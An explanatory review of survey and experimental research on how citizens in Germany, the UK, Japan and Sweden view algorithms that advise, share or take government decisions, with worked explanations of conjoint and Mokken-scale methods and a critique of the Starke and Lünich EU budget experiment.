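# Public attitudes to algorithms that advise, share or take government decisions

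## The roles an algorithm can have in a government decision

Researchers study whether citizens accept algorithms that advise an official, decide together with one, or decide alone. An algorithm here is a set of rules by which a computer turns data about a case into a score, a forecast or a verdict. Many recent systems learn those rules from past cases, and most surveys call them artificial intelligence, or AI. Public administrations already use such systems to forecast health-care needs and flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, and finance ministries use them to simulate policies, as König (2022) describes in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*. People usually accept an algorithm least when it decides alone, though how much less varies a good deal with the country, the decision and the question researchers ask.

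The phrase "AI in government" is too broad for comparing findings about public attitudes, because it covers both a program that alerts a clerk to a missing signature and one that rejects an application without human oversight. The two differ in who has authority over the result, and a single case can illustrate the possible arrangements.

### One building permit, decided in different ways

Suppose a homeowner asks her city for permission to add a storey to her house. The city has a program that compares building plans with the zoning code and earlier decisions.

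In the advisory role, the program supplies information or a recommendation and a human official decides. It might report that the new roof would stand 40 centimetres above the limit and recommend refusing the permit. The official can refuse it, grant it on condition that the roof is lowered, or approve the roof as planned because the code allows exceptions. The official has the final say, which means the authority to accept, change or reject a proposed decision before it takes effect.

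In the co-decision role, the program and the official each hold part of the authority, and neither settles the matter alone. The city might grant the permit when both approve the plans, refuse it when both reject them, and send the file to a planning board when they disagree. Either can make the first proposal. Either can withhold agreement, but neither can impose a result on the other, so they have the final say only jointly. (There are other ways to share authority, such as giving each side's score a fixed weight.)

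In the sovereign role, the program decides alone and no official has to approve. The homeowner uploads her plans and receives a permit or a refusal that is already in force, so nobody can change it beforehand. She may still be able to appeal, but the program's role is still sovereign because an appeal comes after the decision has taken effect. The council that wrote the zoning code and bought the program also has a great deal of power, but over the rules rather than this particular house.

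A human in the loop is a person who takes part in each individual decision, with or without the final say. A clerk who scans a homeowner's drawings for the program is in the loop but has no authority over the decision. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, showed British respondents a similar procedure, in which an administrator "processes the application" while the algorithm makes 100% of the decision. Other versions left 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision to the algorithm. Making half of a decision could mean that the algorithm gives a recommendation that the official weighs equally with her own judgment, that both must agree, or that the program settles every second file by itself. Respondents had to guess which was meant, and the percentages did not show who had the final say.

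*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* reports three studies with UK respondents. One of its measures, "decisional weight", does not identify the AI's role, because weight is a matter of degree and an adviser can have a lot of it. The studies also compared two distinct roles, AI that gives advice and AI that makes decisions by itself.

### Stakes, accuracy and the kind of task

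Other features of a decision, such as its stakes, are easily mistaken for the algorithm's role. A city might let its program decide alone about garden sheds and only advise about hospitals, but the definitions also allow the reverse. If respondents accept the program for sheds and not for hospitals, the size of the possible harm may explain the difference as well as the program's authority does.

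An algorithm's accuracy is also separate from its role. A government could let a program that errs in one case in five decide alone, and use one that errs in one case in a hundred only as an adviser. Many people would probably give more authority to a more accurate system, which is a good reason for studies to vary accuracy and role independently. Otherwise, a dislike of errors will look like a dislike of algorithms in charge.

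The distinction between administrative and political tasks causes the most trouble. Applying a height limit to one house is administrative, but choosing the limit is political because the city first has to decide what it wants, such as more homes, more sunlight or a prettier skyline. König draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who argues that AI optimises goals that somebody has already set, whereas democratic politics partly involves working out what the goals should be. An algorithm can still advise on a political question, and it can decide an administrative one alone.

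In König's own survey, respondents in Germany rated six uses of AI: routine administrative tasks, complex administrative tasks, informing political decisions in places such as ministries, assisting members of parliament, taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take, and standing for election. König describes these as different levels of authority, meaning how much of a decision is left to the algorithm, but the type of task changes along the same scale. Someone who approves of the first use and rejects the fifth may object to an algorithm deciding alone, or to an algorithm having anything to do with political choices. Because authority and task often change together in practice, the scale gives a realistic picture of which uses people would tolerate, but it cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm's role.

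### How researchers measure attitudes

The simplest method is to ask everyone the same rating questions, as König did with 1,115 members of a German online panel, using five-point scales. Because each person rates every use, differences in ratings between the uses cannot come from differences between groups of people. The answers also show how much people support each use, not only which use they prefer.

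Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. König points to surveys by IE University in Spain that asked people whether they favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. A person who only wants a smaller parliament could say yes. Direct comparisons carry another risk, which Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) describe in *Confounding in Survey Experiments*. Respondents may guess the researchers' hypothesis and give the answer they think the researchers expect.

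A vignette experiment shows people a short description of a case and randomly varies one or more of its features. For example, one group might read that an official decides on a building permit, while another reads that a program does. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, random assignment lets researchers interpret differences between the groups' answers as effects of the different versions, plus some random noise. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment of this type on tax, welfare and bail decisions. It compared a human condition with four AI conditions. One of these presented AI positively, and the other three dealt with dependency, contestability and assessability, which roughly mean whether the government comes to rely on the system and whether people can challenge and evaluate it. The 3,594 judgments were split evenly across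 the three kinds of decision so that the researchers could compare conditions within each.

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between or rate profiles with many randomly varied features. Horvath and colleagues recruited 2,143 UK residents in December 2019 and showed them pairs of permit procedures. Each participant made five choices about work visas and five about one of two kinds of parking permit. The procedures differed in the human share of the decision, the algorithm's accuracy (80%, 90% or 99% of its decisions correct), cost, whether an appeal was possible, and whether details of the algorithm were available on request. The visa procedures also differed in who had developed the algorithm, and the parking procedures in what happened to personal data. Each feature varied independently, so more accurate procedures were no more likely than less accurate ones to involve a lot of human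 work.

### The average marginal component effect

A conjoint experiment produces thousands of choices between profiles, which are bundles of features. Researchers usually measure how much one feature mattered by using the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) proposed in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. The AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature changes and the profile's other features stay the same.

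In an invented example, people choose between permit procedures that differ only in whether the program advises or decides alone and whether it is right in 80% or 99% of cases. All four combinations appear equally often. The percentages show how often people choose each procedure, averaged over the alternatives presented with it.

| Invented figures | Program advises | Program decides alone | Difference |
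|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 50% | 20% | −30 points |
| 99% accurate | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

To get the AMCE of deciding alone, relative to advising, take the difference at each level of accuracy and average the two:

AMCE = ½ × (20 − 50) + ½ × (60 − 70) = −20 percentage points.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) formally sets out a shortcut. Because researchers assign the features at random, they can compare the average for all profiles in which the program decides alone (40%) with the average for all profiles in which it advises (60%). The difference is again −20 points.

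Respondents have to pick one procedure from each pair even if they detest both, so a choice share measures preference over the alternatives on offer. The AMCE therefore does not mean that 20% of people object to the sovereign role, or that 40% support it. It also does not mean that the advisory role is always preferred. In the table, a very accurate program that decides alone is chosen more often than a poor one that advises, 60% to 50%.

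The result also depends on the mix of other features. If the four percentages stay the same but the 99% accurate procedures get three times the weight of the others, the AMCE shrinks to ¼ × (−30) + ¾ × (−10) = −15 points, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Hainmueller and colleagues see this dependence as both an advantage and a drawback, since analysts can choose a realistic mix but may not know which mix is realistic.

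*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) can hide effects that differ between people, because it averages over respondents as well as over features. If half of the public strongly prefers an official and the other half just as strongly prefers a program, the AMCE will be zero even though the role matters to everyone.

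The calculation assumes that people judge the fifth pair as they would have if it had come first, and that their answers don't depend on which procedure is on the left. Researchers can check both assumptions against their data. They also have to exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a program that decides alone while an official may alter its decision. They then need further assumptions to estimate effects that involve those combinations.

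### What has to stay constant

Researchers can attribute a difference in acceptance to the algorithm's role only if the versions that respondents compare match in everything else that could affect their answers. For the building permit, this means the same house, outcome for the homeowner, error rate, cost, waiting time, and right to an explanation and an appeal. Suppose one vignette describes an official who "carefully reviews" the plans and another describes a program that decides "within seconds". Random assignment will show which text people prefer, but not whether they care about authority, diligence or speed. Hainmueller and colleagues call such features aliased, and more data from the same two texts will not separate them.

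Matching the texts is still not enough, because readers fill in what the text leaves out. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines this problem with an experiment about military force. Respondents told that a foreign country was a democracy were also more likely to think it wealthy, European and allied with the United States, so a reluctance to attack it might have had little to do with democracy. Versions of a text are information equivalent only if they leave beliefs about such background features unchanged. A reader who learns that a program decides alone may well infer that no appeal exists, that the case is trivial, or that the program must be excellent for the city to trust it that much. These guesses push acceptance in different directions, and it is hard to predict which will have the most effect.

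Dafoe and colleagues tested several remedies. Telling people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating the background details reduced the problem for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. A conjoint experiment is a thorough version of this remedy, but people given a table of accuracy, cost and appeals will still have to guess other details, such as who pays compensation for a mistake. Building chance into the story worked most broadly. In the permit case, respondents could read that the city is trying out both procedures and draws lots to decide which one handles each application. Respondents then cannot infer anything about the house or its owner from the algorithm's role. However, the lottery itself may distract people who dislike it.

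Researchers can also check for the problem directly, by asking respondents afterwards how accurate they thought the program was or whether they thought an appeal was possible. If every version of the text gave the same information on these points but the groups' answers differ, the versions have changed respondents' beliefs about more than the role. Dafoe and colleagues found awareness of the issue in only 14% of the scenario experiments they reviewed.

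How much this matters depends on the question. A mayor who plans to announce that "an algorithm will decide" should care about the whole reaction, including wrong guesses, because real residents will make the same guesses. But those guesses distort the results if the question is only whether people object to an algorithm having the final say.

### Support, legitimacy, fairness and trust

Researchers use "acceptance" to cover several different measures. One is perceived legitimacy, which is how far people regard a way of deciding as proper. Political scientists divide it into three kinds. Input legitimacy concerns citizens' influence, meaning whether decisions reflect what people want. Throughput legitimacy concerns the process that turns those wishes into decisions, including whether it is fair and open to challenge. Output legitimacy concerns whether the results serve their intended purposes.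 A program that decides permit applications quickly and correctly could do well on output legitimacy but badly on input legitimacy if residents have no way to affect the criteria it applies.

Support is a more general judgement for or against a use. König asked respondents to rate their support while bearing in mind that the technology will probably become more advanced, so the ratings concern a future system at least as much as any existing one. Fairness is a narrower judgement than support. Horvath and colleagues asked people both to choose a procedure and to rate the fairness of each one on a seven-point scale. Raising the human share to 75% made people more likely to choose a procedure in two of the three permit tasks, but it detectably raised perceived fairness only for visas, and only slightly. People can want an official involved without thinking the alternative is unfair. They may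 expect an official to be easier to talk to.

Studies measure trust in different things. The trust items in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* are about the government as a whole, such as whether it acts in citizens' best interests, and separate items cover whether "we are losing control" over its important decisions. Someone may trust a government more or less than the software it uses. Respondents also gave their views on how much AI the government should use. About 49% wanted less, 19.3% wanted more and 31.7% thought the current level was just right. These answers measure support for a change, and they depend on how much AI each respondent believes the government already uses.

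## How support changes from routine administration to replacing politicians

In König's German survey, routine administrative tasks were the only one of six uses of AI with an average rating above the midpoint of the five-point scale. Average ratings were below the midpoint for complex administrative tasks, informing decisions in ministries and assisting members of parliament, and very low for AI that takes politicians' decisions or stands for election. Before rating these uses, respondents read a short text about real cases in which AI assists or replaces professionals outside politics. They answered in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

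About 10% scored three or higher on replacing politicians, a measure that averages the ratings for taking politicians' decisions and for standing for election. König based the election item on an AI that ran for mayor in a district of Tokyo. He calls the 10% a respectable share, but three is the midpoint, so the group includes people who are indifferent, as well as any who gave one item a five and the other a one. Active supporters are probably a smaller share. By contrast, about 45% of Germans in IE University's 2021 poll agreed to give some parliamentary seats to an AI, though the proposal also included a smaller parliament.

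### What a strong Mokken scale means

König's six items form a strong Mokken scale, a ranking from the easiest to accept to the hardest in which people who accept one item usually accept the easier ones too. A German who would let AI take politicians' decisions would very probably also let it process changes of address, but many people would allow only the changes of address.

To measure how well answers fit this pattern, researchers count the exceptions, meaning people who accept a harder item and reject an easier one. They compare that count with the number they would expect if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people accept AI for routine tasks and 10 accept it in place of politicians. If the answers were unrelated, 40% of those 10 people, or four of them, would reject AI for routine tasks. If only one actually does, the scale coefficient H for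 this pair of items is

H = 1 − (observed exceptions ÷ expected exceptions) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

H is 1 when there are no exceptions and 0 when the answers are unrelated. By convention, a scale is strong if H for all its items together is at least 0.5. Five-point ratings like König's need a more detailed count, but the logic is the same.

Germans seem to differ in their general readiness to accept AI in government, and a person's total score gives a fair idea of which uses they would accept. The scale doesn't explain why some uses are harder to accept than others. Six uses that gave the algorithm the same role and differed only in how much damage an error could do might form an equally strong scale.

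König also found three pairs of items whose ratings rise and fall together: administration (routine and complex tasks), assistance (to ministries and members of parliament) and replacement (taking politicians' decisions and standing for election). These pairs are compatible with a single scale. Pupils who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic, but their marks on two calculus questions will be more alike than their marks on a calculus question and an arithmetic question.

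### Ideas of democracy and the replacement of politicians

The pairs allowed König to ask whether the same people support AI at each level. He was mainly interested in what respondents want democracy to be. In his account, a liberal-democratic conception values pluralism, meaning open exchange between competing views, and the continuing chance to contest decisions. He compared it with four conceptions that, following the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, he regards as disfigurements of liberal democracy:

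- Technocratic: experts should find the best policies on the basis of knowledge.
- Populist: politics should carry out the one true will of the people as directly as possible.
- Majoritarian-relativist: there is no true popular will, and politics should follow whatever most people currently want.
- Post-democratic: citizens should leave professional politicians to get on with governing.

König expected technocratic respondents to welcome AI, because an algorithm that computes the best decision from data looks like the perfect expert. He expected populists to dislike it for being remote from the people.

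He then ran a regression for each pair of items, which estimates how much support differs between people who differ in one measured characteristic but are alike in the others. For administration and assistance, people's conceptions of democracy made almost no difference to their support. The best predictor by far was general optimism about AI outside politics. People who expect AI to improve medicine or translation tend to accept it in a tax office or a ministry too.

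Conceptions of democracy predicted support for using algorithms to replace politicians, but not for their other uses. The more people endorsed liberal democracy, the less they supported replacement, and this was the strongest association. Populists also opposed replacement. Majoritarian relativists and people with a post-democratic conception were more favourable. König interprets this as the view that whatever works is fine as long as citizens get what they want.

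Technocratic views made no difference even here. König suggests that people who want experts to govern have human experts in mind. This result is slightly less secure than his other findings, because some alternative versions of his technocracy measure showed a weak positive association with support for AI. Discontent with politics also explained little. People who were satisfied with how democracy works were slightly less willing to replace politicians, but disaffection with politicians did not predict support. Few Germans therefore seem to see AI as a remedy for bad politicians.

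Optimism about AI had less than half as much influence on support for replacing politicians as on support for the other uses. König infers that people see a tension between finding optimal solutions and doing democratic politics. If about nine in ten respondents score below the midpoint, their answers also differ little, which makes any predictor look weak and may well account for some of the drop. But the lack of variation cannot explain why conceptions of democracy began to matter for replacing politicians, since it should have weakened their influence too.

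These are all associations in a single survey. König argues that people form their ideas of democracy long before they have opinions about AI in government, so those opinions are unlikely to shape their ideas of democracy. That seems right, although an unmeasured factor could still affect both.

### Advice and replacement in two parliaments

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) report how people in the United Kingdom and Japan responded to two similar survey items in November 2024, when chatbots were already familiar. Respondents rated their support for each from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely). The first item described AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions, which is an advisory role in the terms used here. The second described "AI or robots" making decisions in place of politicians, which is a sovereign role. The researchers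 excluded everyone who skipped a relevant question or answered "don't know", which reduced the British sample from 1,322 to 990 and the Japanese sample from 2,611 to 2,117.

Average support in the UK was 2.12 for algorithms that assist and 1.40 for algorithms that take decisions, which is 0.72 points lower. In Japan the averages were 2.48 and 2.21, a difference of 0.27 points.

A fall of a given size means more when people's answers lie close together, so standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread, allow a fairer comparison of the two falls. British answers had a standard deviation of 1.21 for assistance and 0.86 for taking decisions. These combine to √((1.21² + 0.86²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.05, so the British fall of 0.72 points is 0.72 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.69 standard deviations. In Japan the standard deviation was 1.11 for both items, so the fall of 0.27 points is 0.27 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.24 standard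 deviations. The British fall is more than two and a half times the Japanese one, whether measured in points or standard deviations. It might have been larger if the scale had gone lower, because nearly four in five British respondents gave the sovereign role the lowest possible rating.

Assistance was unpopular too. Almost half of the British respondents did not support it at all, and average support in both countries was below the scale's midpoint of three. In Japan, average support for assistance was 0.52 points below the midpoint, nearly twice the gap between assistance and replacement. AI in parliament was less unpopular when elected representatives still made the decisions, particularly in the UK.

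Pickering and colleagues link the difference between the countries to a long-standing acceptance of robots in Japan and greater anxiety about AI in Britain. This is plausible, but the two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause. For instance, the Japanese sample also trusted its government more.

### Who makes the sharpest distinction

The same surveys covered administration, and Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, report those answers. Adding them to the parliamentary items gives four uses of AI with the same rating scale and almost the same respondents. (The numbers differ slightly because each article includes only people who answered all the questions it needed.)

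In the table, the graduate figures are the difference in average support between people with and without a university degree. The trust figures are the difference in average support associated with one extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale. Both come from regressions that also control for age, sex, trust in other people, willingness to take risks and left–right position. An asterisk marks differences too small to distinguish from zero.

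| Use of AI | Mean, UK | Mean, Japan | Graduates, UK | Graduates, Japan | Trust, UK | Trust, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple administrative tasks | 2.72 | 3.08 | +0.45 | +0.31 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 2.23 | 2.75 | +0.30 | +0.19 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Assisting parliamentarians | 2.12 | 2.48 | +0.29 | +0.02* | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Taking politicians' decisions | 1.40 | 2.21 | −0.09* | −0.08* | +0.02* | +0.05 |

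Support falls in the same order as in Germany. Only simple tasks in Japan scored above the midpoint, and British respondents on average opposed even simple tasks. Respondents rated administration under the heading "uses of AI in politics", which may have lowered its ratings somewhat.

In both countries, graduates support AI in administration more than other people do, as better-educated Germans did in König's survey, but this extra support disappears when AI takes politicians' decisions. The two parliamentary regressions use the same people and the same characteristics, so subtracting one graduate figure from the other shows how much more support falls among graduates than among other people. The difference is about 0.38 points in the UK (0.29 + 0.09) and about 0.10 in Japan.

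Part of the reason is that graduates tend to think better of AI. When Pickering and colleagues also took account of whether people feared AI, thought it beneficial and knew how it could help them, British graduates were 0.16 points less supportive of replacement than non-graduates with similar opinions of AI, and Japanese graduates 0.10 points less. Both differences are statistically significant. The researchers suggest that educated people may support innovation but still worry about handing over political authority.

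Britons with the highest possible trust in government rated assistance about 0.6 points higher than those with the lowest, other things being equal (six steps of 0.10), but trust made no detectable difference to support for replacement. Perhaps people who trust the government expect it to use advice sensibly and see no reason to take decisions away from it. In Japan, more trusting people were more favourable to both, by roughly half a point for assistance and 0.3 for replacement. They may expect the government to manage AI competently even when the AI takes the decisions.

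As in Germany, so many British respondents rated replacement at the bottom of the scale that there is little variation to predict, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change in trust is real. The Japanese data are more useful because the answers to both parliamentary items were equally spread out. In Japan, one extra point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI has many beneficial applications raised support for assistance by 0.18 points and for replacement by only 0.07. The British figures were 0.23 and 0.08. A good opinion of AI therefore increases support for the sovereign role less than support for assistance, even where lack of variation cannot explain the difference, which makes König's interpretation of his German result more convincing.

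### Separating the algorithm's role from the political stakes

In König's items, the algorithm's authority and the political stakes rise together, so it is unclear which of them lowers support. The British and Japanese figures help to separate the two, because the four uses do not all differ in the same way. Simple and complex administrative tasks differ in the work but not in the role described, since respondents read that AI would be "performing" the tasks in both cases. Support was still lower for complex tasks, by 0.49 points in the UK and 0.33 in Japan. Respondents may have assumed that complex work gives a program more discretion, although they were not told this.

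People in Japan rated AI that supports parliamentarians 0.27 points lower than AI that performs complex administrative tasks, even though the first leaves decisions to the parliamentarians and the second apparently does the work itself. This fall is as large as the one from assisting politicians to taking their decisions. The British difference was in the same direction, but at 0.11 points it is too small to support a firm conclusion. At least in Japan, then, people seem to object to AI in politics even when elected representatives keep the final say.

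The fall in support between assisting politicians and replacing them remains the best evidence about the effect of the algorithm's role, since both items concern elected politicians. But the items also differ in wording. The advisory item included a benefit, "better decisions", while the sovereign item included no benefit and mentioned robots. Some of the 0.72-point fall in Britain may be a reaction to this wording.

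A Swedish survey makes the opposite comparison, keeping the role constant and varying the type of decision. *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk, uses postal and online answers collected in late 2024 from 1,801 people, half of those eligible in a random national sample. Respondents said whether it was appropriate for computers to make decisions about tax declarations, income support and citizenship. Other questions described computers deciding "instead of civil servants", which is close to the sovereign role, although the researchers did not tell respondents whether an official could step in before a decision took effect.

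For tax declarations, 76.6% of respondents agreed at least to some extent that computer decisions were appropriate. The figure was 28.6% for income support, the means-tested payment for people who cannot otherwise support themselves, and 24.7% for citizenship. Agreement was therefore about 50 percentage points higher for tax declarations than for the other two, although the algorithm's role was the same in all three.

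The respondents' expectations suggest why. About three quarters thought that computers would take less account of people's situation, and around 70% expected less transparency, with little variation between the three kinds of decision. Expectations about legal security differed much more. 72.4% believed that computers would make tax decisions more legally secure, compared with 45.9% for income support and 36.3% for citizenship. Most Swedes apparently accept less attention to personal circumstances in tax decisions, whereas an official who decides on income support is supposed to consider the applicant's individual situation.

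The stakes are probably not the only reason for the difference. Swedish adults declare their taxes every year, often by confirming figures the tax agency has already filled in, while few ever apply for citizenship. People also have a good deal of trust in the agency, as Sundberg and colleagues point out. Familiarity with the service probably mattered more than awareness of automation, because 76.9% of respondents did not know that computers already make some public-sector decisions. The word "computers" may also have sounded less threatening than "AI" would have.

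The Swedish percentages and British averages come from different questions, so their sizes are not comparable. Still, most Swedes accepted a computer that decides about tax, while British respondents on average opposed an AI that only helps members of parliament. This suggests that whether an algorithm advises or decides is not enough to predict support.

Replacing politicians with AI also takes away voters' choice of who decides, a loss that has little to do with algorithms. König mentions research by the political scientist Eri Bertsou, who found that citizens like independent human experts to design and carry out policies but not to take the decisions. None of the surveys here asked people to rate a panel of unelected experts alongside the AI, so resistance to replacement may come as much from attachment to elected politicians as from dislike of machines. To estimate how the AI's role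 affects support, researchers would need experiments that vary whether a human has the final say over the same decision.

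## Experiments that give or deny a human the final say

An experiment on the European Union's annual budget comes close to giving or denying a human the final say. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, gave 572 people in Germany one of three short texts, picked at random, about how the EU decides what to spend. In the first, politicians draw up the budget by themselves. In the second, they debate and pass an algorithm's proposal, and in the third, the algorithm does nearly everything.

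All the texts began with the budget's size and aims and the same pie chart of the spending, and differed only in their account of who decides. In the politicians' version, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the budget, and the member states' governments and the European Parliament debate it, negotiate and change it if necessary. In the hybrid version, computers at the European Court of Auditors gather all the data available to the EU, and an "artificial intelligence" calculates the optimal distribution of the money within a few hours. Politicians then debate and negotiate this proposal, and can change it. In the algorithm's version, the calculation is the same, but the auditors only check the result before the Commission's president and its budget commissioner sign it.

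Starke and Lünich describe the hybrid as politicians and AI deciding together. But in this report's terms the algorithm advises, since politicians can rewrite its whole proposal before the budget takes effect.

### How respondents rated the procedures

To measure input legitimacy, Starke and Lünich asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, respondents rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Output legitimacy had two parts. Goal attainment was whether people expected the procedure to achieve four of the EU's aims, such as better environmental protection. Decision favourability was whether they accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision. All answers were on five-point scales.

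Goal attainment is reported as an ordinary average. For every other measure, the researchers used structured means modelling, which estimates the attitude behind several related answers, so the wording of any one question matters less. This method sets the average for politicians alone at zero and gives the other averages as differences from it, roughly in points on the five-point scale. In the table, an asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

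| Measure | Politicians alone | Hybrid | Algorithm alone | Change when the algorithm joins | Change when politicians lose their say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0 | −0.262 | −0.494 | −0.262 | −0.232 |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0 | −0.070 | −0.346 | −0.070* | −0.276 |
| Goal attainment | 3.37 | 3.29 | 3.15 | −0.08* | −0.14* |
| Decision favourability | 0 | +0.025 | −0.347 | +0.025* | −0.372 |

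Respondents rated decisions by the algorithm alone lowest on every measure. Starke and Lünich had expected people to think an algorithm would produce better results than politicians, but found the opposite. All versions showed the same pie chart, so respondents were less willing to accept the same budget when they believed a computer had decided it.

### How much legitimacy is lost at each step

The last two columns of the table split each fall into two steps. For input legitimacy the sum is

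0.494 = 0.262 + 0.232.

About 53% of the fall (0.262 ÷ 0.494) happens as soon as an algorithm makes the proposal, and the other 47% when politicians lose the power to change it. For throughput legitimacy the sum is

0.346 = 0.070 + 0.276,

so only about 20% of the fall happens when the algorithm joins and 80% when politicians lose their say. For decision favourability, the whole fall happens when politicians lose their say. Goal attainment fell by 0.22 points in total, a little over a third of it when the algorithm joined. The total is statistically significant, but neither step is by itself.

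People seem to care about different things when judging their own influence than when judging the process or the result. A computer's draft budget made citizens feel less involved even if parliament debated it afterwards. But respondents found the process about equally fair, and the budget equally acceptable, as long as politicians could still change the draft.

Some figures in the article are inconsistent. The text gives a difference of 0.014 in goal attainment between the hybrid and the algorithm alone, but their averages, 3.29 and 3.15, differ by 0.14. The text also gives a difference of 0.25 in decision favourability between politicians alone and the hybrid, but in the table of averages it is 0.025. The smaller figure must be right, because the reported p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, is 0.809. A difference of 0.262 in input legitimacy,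 which is close to 0.25, has a p-value of 0.011. The table also shows the hybrid's throughput legitimacy as 0.070 above that of politicians alone, but the differences in the text and their p-values fit only if it is 0.070 below.

Starke and Lünich also mislabel the results for two of their hypotheses. They count as confirmed their prediction that politicians alone would score higher than the hybrid on throughput legitimacy, although their test found no significant difference. They reject their prediction that the hybrid would score higher than the algorithm alone, although their data support it.

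The percentages are rough, as each group had only about 190 people. The p-value for the 0.070 fall in throughput legitimacy is 0.481, which means that the fall is about 0.705 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.070 ÷ 0.705 ≈ 0.10, and the 95% confidence interval is

0.070 ± 1.96 × 0.10,

or anything from a fall of 0.27 to a rise of 0.13. The hybrid might have no effect on throughput legitimacy, or it might reduce it as much as it reduced input legitimacy.

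A similar calculation compares the sizes of the two steps. For throughput legitimacy, the second step is 0.206 points larger than the first, with a standard error of about 0.17, so chance could easily explain the gap. For decision favourability, the gap is 0.397 points, with a standard error of about 0.18, and is harder to attribute to chance. The decision favourability result is therefore better evidence that removing the politicians' say does more damage than bringing in the algorithm.

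For input legitimacy, the bottom of the scale may have limited how far the score could fall in the second step. Politicians alone scored only 1.90 out of 5, so a fall of 0.494 brings the average to about 1.4, close to the lowest possible score of 1.

### The signatures on the algorithm's budget

In the version that Starke and Lünich call independent decision-making by an algorithm, two members of the Commission still sign the budget, so the algorithm's role is not quite sovereign. Respondents were not told, however, that the members could refuse or change anything. This resembles formal sign-off, where a human must approve the decision but may exercise little independent judgment.

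Respondents seem to have noticed the signatures on the algorithm's budget. When asked to rate the role of politicians or political institutions from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.45 for politicians alone, 3.41 for the hybrid and 2.63 for the algorithm alone, which is well above the minimum. A budget with no signatures might have scored even worse than the algorithm's budget did.

The signatures replaced a debate among elected governments and a directly elected parliament. Starke and Lünich suggest that people accept the hybrid because politicians can modify or overrule the algorithm. But respondents who disliked the algorithm's version may have objected to parliament's absence, and might have objected equally to a budget from a committee of economists. To isolate the effect of the final say, an experiment would need to give the same politicians the same proposal in both versions, but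 let them change it in only one.

The comparison between the hybrid and the algorithm alone is still cleaner than the one between politicians and the hybrid, because both AI versions describe the calculation in the same words. Phrases such as "optimal distribution" and "within a few hours" may have made the algorithm look better or worse, but equally so in both versions.

The study's sample limits how far its results apply. The respondents were unpaid volunteers from an online panel for academic research, and 59% had a tertiary education. All were in Germany, where people are more favourable than the European average both to the EU and to algorithms in politics. In a 2019 poll that Starke and Lünich mention, 43% of Dutch respondents but only 19% of Portuguese ones supported letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The researchers also changed one measure after registering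 their plan. They dropped "just", "reliable" and "trustworthy" from the six items planned for throughput legitimacy because the other three fitted their statistical model better. Those words are close to common worries about algorithms, so the full measure could have given a different answer.

### Sites for wind turbines

*With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) again compared human and hybrid decisions, with a larger and more representative sample, but had no version in which the algorithm decides alone. The decision was where to put new wind turbines. The 1,205 respondents matched the German population in age, gender and education. They answered in July and August 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted Germany's gas supply.

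In the hybrid version, an AI proposes sites using technical and geographical data, the make-up of the local population and how far residents accept wind power. In the human version, a citizens' council discusses possible areas and makes a preliminary choice. A regional authority has to approve the sites in both versions, so officials have the final say and only the source of the proposal changes.

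| Measure | Human minus hybrid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.34 |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Goal attainment | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Decision favourability | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

The results closely match those of the EU experiment, with the hybrid again lowering input legitimacy by about a quarter of a point and making no detectable difference to the other measures. The intervals are also narrower. A fall in throughput legitimacy of more than about 0.11 points is unlikely here, whereas in the EU experiment it could have been as large as 0.27.

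But the two versions may have looked similar to participants. When Lünich and colleagues asked how large a part technical applications played in the decision, answers averaged about 3.6 out of 5 for the hybrid and 3.2 for the human version. In the EU experiment, answers to a similar question about automation averaged 4.16 for the hybrid and 2.11 for politicians alone. If readers of the human version assumed that planners would use a lot of technology, they had less reason to rate it differently from the hybrid.

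An obvious explanation for the loss of input legitimacy, unrelated to AI itself, is that a citizens' council gives residents a visible chance to speak, while the AI used only data about them. Lünich and colleagues accept that their experiment compares two whole arrangements and cannot isolate the effect of AI. They add that German planners don't routinely set up such councils, so the gap might be smaller in a comparison with an ordinary planning procedure.

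Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a sense of emergency changes people's views. Urgency might make people more willing to use whatever works, including AI, or it might make them want an accountable human in charge. Half of the respondents read a statement in which Robert Habeck, then economics minister, described energy as a weapon. Reading it made no detectable difference to how they rated the human version relative to the hybrid. Respondents may have learned little from it, since even those who did not read it gave national security a moderate role in the decision.

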